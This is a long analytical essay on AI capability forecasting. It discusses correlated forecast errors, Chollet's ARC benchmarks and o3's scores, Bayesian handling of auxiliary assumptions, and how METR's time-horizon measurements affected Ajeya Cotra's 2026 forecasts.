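Some of the gap on MATH came from whether forecasters knew about recent results. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they had not taken Minerva into account. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), suggests that the experts may have done better just because they heard about Minerva in time. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The tournament was therefore not a test of forecasters unaware of the first miss.

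### Which misses share a cause

The contest and the tournament together produced six forecasts of AI capabilities that were far off. In June 2022, Google's Minerva held the MATH record and Chinchilla, from Google's sister company DeepMind, held the MMLU record. Both were very large language models built during the surge of interest that followed GPT-3. A year later, GPT-4 held both records. A version that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics reached 69.6% on MATH, and GPT-4 set the MMLU record with only five worked examples in its prompt.

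The 2023 MATH score missed the 2021 forecast of 21% by even more than the 2022 score had missed its forecast, but it was hardly a second surprise. Steinhardt had published new forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva, and the 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below what he expected. Treating the 2023 score as a second failure of the same size would count the 2021 theory's error twice.

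Statisticians have a standard way to express how much information correlated data contain. Suppose a theory makes n forecasts whose errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two errors is r. The average error then has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

because each of the n errors contributes its own variance and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ², all divided by n². With k independent errors the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent questions:

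k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten questions with r = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Questions | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the errors on a contest's questions have an average correlation of r, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/r, however many are added. Six misses with r = 0.6 count as 1.5 independent misses, and a hundred more benchmarks of the same kind would barely raise that number. A question on a different subject, such as robustness or hydrogen prices, adds much more information because its error is less correlated with the rest. Metaculus applies the same idea when it scores forecasting bots, giving less weight to groups of related questions, according to *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap*.

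The correction makes the experts' lead over the superforecasters much smaller. Four questions with r = 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent questions, so at an average of one and a half bits each they provide about two bits of evidence in total. The ratio falls from 65 to between 4 and 5, and the experts' share falls from 98% to about 82%. This is only a rule of thumb, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not a product of likelihoods, and nobody has measured r for these questions.

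The correlation also makes the original contest weaker evidence against the forecasters. If their 90% ranges are accurate and the four questions are independent, two or more results will fall outside the ranges about 5% of the time. If the MATH and MMLU forecasts always miss together, that rises to about 11%.

### Counting one signal several times

Few people make this correction unprompted. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each drew an independent, unbiased signal of the number. One group saw all four signals. The other saw the signal from computer A and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. Both groups had the same information, since the second group could double each average and subtract A to recover the other signal. Before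 starting, participants had to answer control questions about how the signals and averages were produced.

In one of the ten tasks, the true number was 88 and the signals were 122, 90, 68 and 5, which average about 71. The second group saw 122, 106, 95 and 64, which average about 97 because the high first signal is part of every message. The median answer was 71 in the first group and 87.5 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction that double counting would produce. The mistake cost the second group almost half of what a participant typically earned for accuracy.

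Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (didn't correct for it at all). Their online appendix gives a median of 0.68 for the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 for the other group. Scores clustered near the two ends, so most people either corrected for the overlap or ignored it almost completely. When payments were tripled, people worked longer, but the median was still 0.65.

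Most participants could do the arithmetic once they noticed that there was something to correct, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The bias disappeared with only two computers and one average. When the experimenters kept two computers but sent more messages about the same two signals, the bias came back, rising by about 0.34 on the scale. Making people switch between overlapping and separate messages, which drew their attention to the difference, cut the bias by 0.25.

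People following AI in 2022 were in a worse position than these participants because they had no diagram showing which messages contained Minerva's score. The score reached them through the contest result, comments on it, revised forecasts and other people's changes of mind.

### Strong update or weak update

If six forecasts failed because they shared an assumption, the failures show that the assumption was wrong, even if they amount to only one or two independent tests. A plausible candidate is the assumption that early results on MATH were a good guide to later progress. When the contest opened, the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the dataset's creators had warned that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. The forecasters extended this very short record and didn't allow enough for what researchers would do once they started working on the test. In *Personal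 forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland admits this mistake and says he also gave too little weight to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

The best evidence for a lasting flaw comes from forecasts made after Minerva. If one lucky model had caused the 2022 miss, forecasters who knew about it should have done well from then on. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did, but Hypermind's forecasters put the 2023 MMLU score far too low again, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models would beat their median. The tournament's superforecasters were also still too low after their second round. Both groups made these errors after the first surprise, so the errors are new evidence, at least against them.

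At least one forecast was too high rather than too low. On a Metaculus question that Lifland opened in 2022, the community predicted that AI would score 80.6 on the harder part of QuALITY by the start of 2025. The actual result was 69.7.

When a reader proposed that human-level AI should also come sooner than expected, since the forecasts kept underestimating progress, Lifland argued for a weaker update. He replied that MATH and MMLU were few data points, and that an earlier study of Metaculus questions had found no such bias. He thought the two tests were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the study's result. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) covered 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 would happen, but only 11 did. On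 16 questions with numerical answers, half the results were faster than predicted and half slower, but only two fell in the middle half of the predicted range, where eight should have been. Forecasters who are overconfident in both directions will sometimes badly underestimate progress even if they aren't biased towards predicting slow progress.

Dillon's data should be discounted in the same way as Steinhardt's, because the questions may be correlated. If they were independent, the probability of a shortfall as large as 11 against an expected 17.5 would be 2.5%. Dillon warned that this was a lower bound, because a general slowdown would affect many questions at once. An average correlation of just 0.1 would multiply the variance by five and raise the probability to about one in six. The shortfall is therefore very little evidence that forecasters expected too much. Lifland could use the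 study to say that earlier forecasts had not shown a bias towards slow progress, but hardly to show the opposite bias.

A later study, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), weakens his argument more directly. It examined 69 resolved questions and again found no bias overall. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the average. A pooled record can therefore look unbiased even when every forecast of the kind that failed in 2022 errs in the same direction. Prieto questioned the relevance of some of the computing questions, since the supercomputers they covered mostly run numerical simulations. He also treated the questions as independent in his significance tests, which therefore probably overstate the evidence for a difference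 between benchmarks and the other topics.

Lifland raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, which implies a likelihood ratio of at most 2.25, or just over one bit. His median date moved from about 2060 to about 2050. He attributed the change partly to MATH and partly to other people's arguments and his own reflection. He called his way of turning such results into dates "very brittle", because he had no clear model of which capabilities were still missing. He moved his forecast for an Olympiad gold further, from 2047 to 2033, but that was still eight years too late.

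A one-bit update seems about right for forecasts of transformative AI, but too small for forecasts of benchmarks. The contest tested the method of forecasting scores on new language tests from a few early results, and that method did badly enough to justify abandoning it. Drawing conclusions about the date of human-level AI also requires assuming that benchmark scores track whatever AI still lacks, which none of these questions tested.

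Raising every benchmark forecast by a large margin, as the MATH result might suggest, would have made three of the five median benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* worse. The report covers 421 people who predicted scores for the end of 2025. Their median was nearly exact on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%) and on open-ended machine-learning research tasks. It was seven points too high on a software-engineering test, and too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, by 13 and 20 points. Most of these people already expected fast progress, so their success doesn't show that the forecasters of 2021 had learned anything. The biggest underestimate was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the median forecaster put at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

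## François Chollet's theory and OpenAI's o3

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles in 2019 that he thought would show what AI systems lacked. Language models scored close to zero on them for years. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, Chollet called it a breakthrough and argued that o3 worked differently from the models he had criticised. He had published no probability for such a result, so readers cannot score him in bits the way they could score Christiano and Yudkowsky. They have to judge which of his claims the result counts against, and whether his explanation was a fair revision or an excuse.

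### Skill without intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability that would work on other tasks, but a chess program need not have such an ability. Chollet concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning many new tasks.

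His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was meant to be such a test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles require no language, only ideas that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 puzzles private so that nobody could train on them.

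Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model runs it, which he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". Such a model can become very good at anything its training data cover, but however large it is, it should fail when a puzzle needs a program it has never stored. The results fit this prediction for four years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. But programs that simply tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50%, so a good score did not necessarily require much intelligence.

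### What o3 did

Chollet reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the test. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computing power. The costs below use a later price estimate, and the last row is calculated from the published token counts (a token is a short piece of text).

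| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve them. The cost of running o3 is uncertain, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at low compute, or about $17 each. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

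Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He also wrote that o3 was not AGI (artificial general intelligence) because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He added that ARC Prize had said all year that passing the test would not prove AGI.

Chollet's explanation, which he acknowledged was speculative, was that o3 searches over programs. Before answering, o3 writes out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps. Chollet treated each chain as a program in ordinary language, built from pieces the model had already learned. He supposed that o3 explores many such chains, with a second model rating how promising they are. On this account, o3 could recombine old knowledge into a new program while working on the puzzle, which earlier language models could not do.

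The token counts are some evidence against the strongest version of this account. The high-compute setting used more attempts of the same length, but o3 earned most of its score with only six. Using 172 times as much compute added only 12 points. Searching through an enormous number of chains therefore cannot explain most of o3's success, unless much of the search happens inside a single chain, where the model can try an idea and abandon it.

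### Dividing the blame

Chollet's theory implied a low score for o3 only when combined with three auxiliary assumptions: that o3 retrieves learned patterns as earlier models did, that the puzzles were new to it, and that solving them takes adaptation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experiments always test a theory together with such assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, a limitation known as the *Duhem problem*.

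An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much o3's score should lower confidence in Chollet's theory (T) and how much in the assumption that o3 works like earlier language models (A). Suppose that in 2024 the observer gave T a probability of 80% and A a probability of 50%, and treated them as independent. A score of 75.7% would be nearly impossible if both were true. The likelihoods of that score under the other combinations of T and A are guesses in this example.

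| | Before | Likelihood of the score | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 2.3% |
| T true, A false | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 69.0% |
| T false, A true | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 11.5% |
| Both false | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 17.2% |

The products add up to 0.174, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. T falls from 80% to 71%, while A falls from 50% to 14%. The assumption falls more because the observer was less sure of it to begin with. If she had been 95% sure that o3 worked like its predecessors, the same calculation would have cut T to 32% and left A at 75%. The philosopher Jon Dorling used this method in 1979 to explain why astronomers kept Newton's theory when the moon's motion disagreed with their calculations. They were much surer of the theory than of the assumption that tidal friction was negligible.

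An observer who saves a theory in this way must lower her confidence in it if the assumption she doubted turns out to be true. In the first example, if she later learns that o3 does work like earlier models, T drops from 71% to 17%, because a false assumption can no longer explain the result. OpenAI had described o1, the model before o3, as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Whether such a model works "like earlier models" depends partly on definitions. Chollet's theory is safer if it covers only models that answer at once than if it covers everything built on a language model.

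The assumption that ARC measures adaptation is also partly to blame. By the time of o3, a combination of cheap competition programs could score 81% on private puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Someone who already suspected this would take o3's score as evidence about the puzzles and change their mind less about language models. But if Chollet relies much on this defence, he must also give up the earlier low scores as evidence for his theory.

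### When an amendment is fair

Astronomers in the 1840s found that Uranus was off its predicted path. They kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This amendment implied where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both amendments were reasonable at the time because each gave observers something new to check. It would have been unreasonable to keep Vulcan after the searches failed by making it smaller or better hidden each time.

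A theory that can explain any result must spread its probability across many results, so it never fails badly but also gains little from a success. Suppose a precise theory puts 80% on the next model scoring below 20% on some test, and 5% on each of the four higher 20-point bands. A flexible theory puts 20% on each of the five bands. If the model scores 10%, the precise theory gains two bits of evidence relative to the flexible one. If the model scores 70%, the precise theory loses two bits.

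Gary Marcus's reaction to a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the danger. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds symbolic models of its surroundings, because he had argued for such methods for nearly a decade. If he would have taken a low score as evidence that language models lack symbolic world models, and takes a high score as evidence that symbolic world models work, then the score barely supports his theory. Astra's use of symbolic models is better evidence, provided that his opponents expected it to succeed without them. In the same post, Marcus also made a prediction that could prove wrong, since he suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

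Philosophers disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting data than for fitting them afterwards. William Whewell thought successful predictions were especially strong evidence. John Stuart Mill and later John Maynard Keynes replied that a theory fits the facts equally well whichever came first. Bayes' rule appears to support Mill's view, since P(E | T) has no term for whether the theory or the evidence came first.

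A coin example adapted from the philosopher Patrick Maher explains much of the appeal of prediction. Suppose one forecaster in a hundred has a method that works for coin tosses. If someone calls ten tosses correctly in advance, the odds that she has such a method rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, because luck would produce ten correct calls only once in 1,024 tries. If she writes down the same ten results after seeing them, the odds don't change, since anybody could do that. The date of her list matters because it shows whether she predicted the results or copied them. Statisticians guard against a similar problem when they penalise flexible curves, which can fit past data too easily.

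Old data can support a theory as strongly as new data if the theorist did not use them to build it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades when Einstein's general relativity accounted for it in 1915 without being adjusted to fit it.

Chollet's amendment falls between the two cases. He used o3's score to decide that o3 was a program searcher, so also counting the score as support for that description would be double counting. But he had the idea of program search well before o3. His 2019 paper described an intelligent system as one that writes programs, and it recommended research on program synthesis. He also acknowledged that o3 was not quite what he had meant, because its "programs" are sentences that a computer cannot run and check.

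### The later tests

ARC Prize has since released two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a move from passive puzzles to agents that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings.

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
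|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (November 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2%, or 100% with an adapter (December 2026) |

The 24% for ARC-AGI-2 is the best private score in that year's competition, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it cost $0.20 a puzzle. A year later, four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

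Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When it came out, the leading model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored under 1%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

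### The believers' excuse

A low score also challenged believers in rapid progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. OpenAI had claimed that the model solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Anyone who expected general ability to carry over to simple games should have become less confident in that theory, unless they could attribute the low score to something else.

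OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness lowered the model's score by making it lose its earlier reasoning. OpenAI could check this explanation, and when it turned on the two settings, the score tripled. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Without such a check, blaming the testers is an easy excuse for any disappointing release, and it deserves as little credit as a sceptic's claim that a successful model must have seen the answers.

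ARC Prize's own later tests further support the excuse. Gemini 4 Argon, from a different company, also rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with an adapter. So the auxiliary assumption that the standard harness lets models show their full ability was false, and believers were right to blame it for some of Sol's shortfall. But most of the shortfall remained, since three times 7.8% is only about 23%, on games that people can solve completely. That remainder was evidence against the expectation that Sol would play as well as it did mathematics.

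A sceptic can make the opposite mistake and give the harness too much credit, as Constantin (2026) does in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness added 37 points to Astra's score, but on ARC Prize's own setup, OpenAI's models had gained 54.9 points in about two months, rising from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### What Chollet's amendment predicted

Chollet's clearest new prediction in December 2024 was that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored about 3%, though it was not the model originally tested. Chollet had early test data when he made the prediction, and ARC Prize had designed the new puzzles to be hard for AI. Someone with a rival theory and the same information would also have expected a low score, so the likelihood ratio was close to one and the result is little evidence for his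 theory.

He also claimed, too broadly, that a system like o3 could not learn to produce and judge its chains of thought by itself, and depended on examples labelled by human experts. Within about a month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. This doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained o3, but it shows that such systems don't always need examples labelled by experts.

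Chollet's central idea has done better. If models adapt by building something new while they work, more reasoning should help on unfamiliar tasks. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Astra also turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves, which looks a lot like writing a program. Chollet's preferred method, programs that a computer can run and check, now works very well on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by having agents write and test a program for each puzzle.

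This is only moderate evidence for Chollet over his rivals. Most people who believe in scaling would also expect a model to do better with more time to reason, and Frieder's agents run on a large language model released long after o3. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. One competitor reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with a tiny model of 76 million parameters trained from scratch. This fits critics' suspicion that the test partly rewards skill at its own kind of puzzle.

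Other claims of Chollet's have become too vague to test. He wrote after o3 that further progress would need new ideas, and ARC Prize (2025) repeated a year later that AGI still needs them, but nearly any improved system contains an idea that someone could call new. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that the era of simply scaling up models is over and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt. This claim could be proved wrong if it ruled out some score for a larger model trained in the old way. The amended theory can still rule one out, because it implies that a model that answers immediately, without reasoning steps, should fail a new ARC test however large it is. If one passed, Chollet would have no obvious assumption left to revise in the theory's defence.

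His amendment was therefore legitimate, since it used an idea he already held and still rules something out. Chollet's theory has been a better guide to how models succeed than to when they will. It did not imply that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, and people who used it to forecast dates should have moved their forecasts earlier after Astra.

In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 contained such tasks when it came out. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, targets an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, a low AI score won't show that the gap Chollet described still exists.

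## Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecast and the time-horizon trend

An ARC-AGI score can't go above 100%, so the test stops being informative once models master it. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling as long as METR can find longer tasks, which makes it a popular scale for forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recounts that on 14 January she predicted the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was far too low and raised it to over 100 hours. In November METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

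### How METR measures a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

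P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and about a tenth when β = 0.6.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, not the time the model works, which is usually much shorter. Someone who already knew the project would also be quicker. The model's chance of success varies across two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results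 on the rest.

Better results can also lower a model's fitted time horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original fit, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

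### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra, who now works at METR, started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, that would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Each of these figures implies a rate of growth:

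| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Place in the forecasts | Doubling time needed, from five hours a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | January, 20th percentile | 230 days |
| 24 hours | January, median | 161 days |
| 40 hours | January, 80th percentile | 122 days |
| 100 hours | March, lower limit of her guess | 84 days |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR tested it in February and estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, whereas growth at the pace of Cotra's median would have given about 7. But the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included 7. If the lower half of that interval gives the size of the error, 12 hours is about 1.3 standard deviations above 7 on a logarithmic scale. The result would then favor a theory that predicted exactly 12 hours over one that predicted 7 by a factor of e^(1.3²/2), or about 2.3. That is little more than one bit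 of evidence, and the long upper half of the interval suggests it was less.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. She put more weight on the 19 software-engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These results help show that the estimate wasn't just an extrapolation from short tasks, but they come from the same test runs, so counting both in full would count the same evidence twice. Cotra also cited projects outside METR's suite, in which AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. Each would take people weeks or months, though she noted that these projects had unusually precise specifications.

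She concluded that after ten more months at this pace, agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to her January percentiles, gives that outcome a probability of about 1%. Moving from 1% to better than even requires a likelihood ratio of about 100, or between six and seven bits of evidence, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 supplied only about one bit. The browser and the compiler would have to supply most of the rest, unless her January forecast had much fatter tails than a bell curve. She may have been overconfident in January, in which case her revision also corrected that.

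In both January and March, Cotra gave a 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In between, other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, it seemed about right again. If the forecasters' criticism had lowered her estimate to 7%, the return to 10% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

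This update is much smaller than the one to her horizon forecast, which makes sense because automating research also takes judgement and creativity. AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at both, and longer software tasks test these skills only indirectly. She thought full automation was much more likely in the next three or five years than in 2026, though she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out 2026. In November, she reacted far more strongly to METR's study inside Anthropic, calling it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

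### New tasks and a corrected formula

Two weeks after Cotra's January forecast, METR revised its task suite, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
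| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

These models had not changed, but the older ones scored lower on the revised tasks and the newer ones higher, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, with the original estimates still used for the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is measuring.

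The remeasurement is evidence about past progress because the models attempted tasks that weren't used in the old estimates. It gives some support to anyone who thought progress had sped up since 2023. But 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite, some with different definitions, so the 131-day estimate isn't a second confirmation alongside the 165-day one. A forecaster should replace the old figure with the new one and apply the change to every model. Comparing GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would suggest that the horizon grew 2.3-fold between them, when it grew 1.5-fold on the revised tasks.

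Remeasurement can also reduce an apparent shortfall. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might have raised the time horizon to eight hours by then. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was faster than before but not by much, with a doubling time of about 135 days compared with 185 in 2024. On the revised tasks, GPT-5 has a horizon of about three and a half hours, which reduces the shortfall but leaves most of it.

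On 3 March, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon already includes it, and could have been as high as 15 hours before. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Subtracting that from three years of growth would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 136, so the trend hardly changed.

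Unlike the new tasks, the corrected formula added no observations of models, so the drop in recent horizons is not evidence that progress slowed. Anyone who updated on the uncorrected figure should redo the update with the corrected one.

### Why 27 hours doesn't settle the forecast

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours, measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is just above Cotra's January median, which makes her March revision look like an overreaction. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is faster than the 122 days that even her 80th percentile required.

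The two figures are hard to reconcile on the old scale. At that rate, the horizon would double two and a half times in the nine months from February to November, growing by a factor of 5.7. Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 68, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would have reached 30. A horizon of 27 hours in November implies slightly less than five hours in February.

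Perhaps METR overestimated Opus 4.6's time horizon by more than its interval allowed, or growth after February was slower than the overall trend. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, and METR had already found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

The 27 hours therefore can't be compared directly with either forecast. Cotra made both with METR's existing kind of task in mind, and she warned in March that METR might struggle to create enough new tasks of that kind. The old suite can't reliably test the forecasts either, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and nearly all of her January range is above that.

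A proper comparison needs the same models' scores on both sets of tasks. If Opus 4.6 scored 5 hours on the new tasks, for example, 27 hours on those tasks would correspond to about 65 hours on the old ones. The January forecast would then have been much too low, and the March forecast too high so far. Even this conversion would be rough, because the ratio between the two scales may change as tasks get longer.

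Until someone publishes such scores, the growth rate is the better guide, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by adding uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The January forecast was therefore probably too low, though by how much is unclear. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

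### Noise, level shifts and slope changes

A model can score above the trend line because of measurement noise, a *level shift* (a one-off jump after which progress continues at its old rate), or a *slope change* (a lasting change in the rate). Results from later models help distinguish these explanations.

| Cause | Gap above the old line afterwards | Effect on later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one measurement | Disappears | None |
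| Level shift | Stays the same | All come earlier by a fixed period |
| Slope change | Keeps growing | The further off they are, the more time is saved |

*METR Time Horizons* considers a temporary speed-up that leaves horizons permanently above the old trend. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then every seven months again, the two fast years would contain 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, making horizons about ten times longer than otherwise. Every later milestone would come about two years early, but the lead would stop growing.

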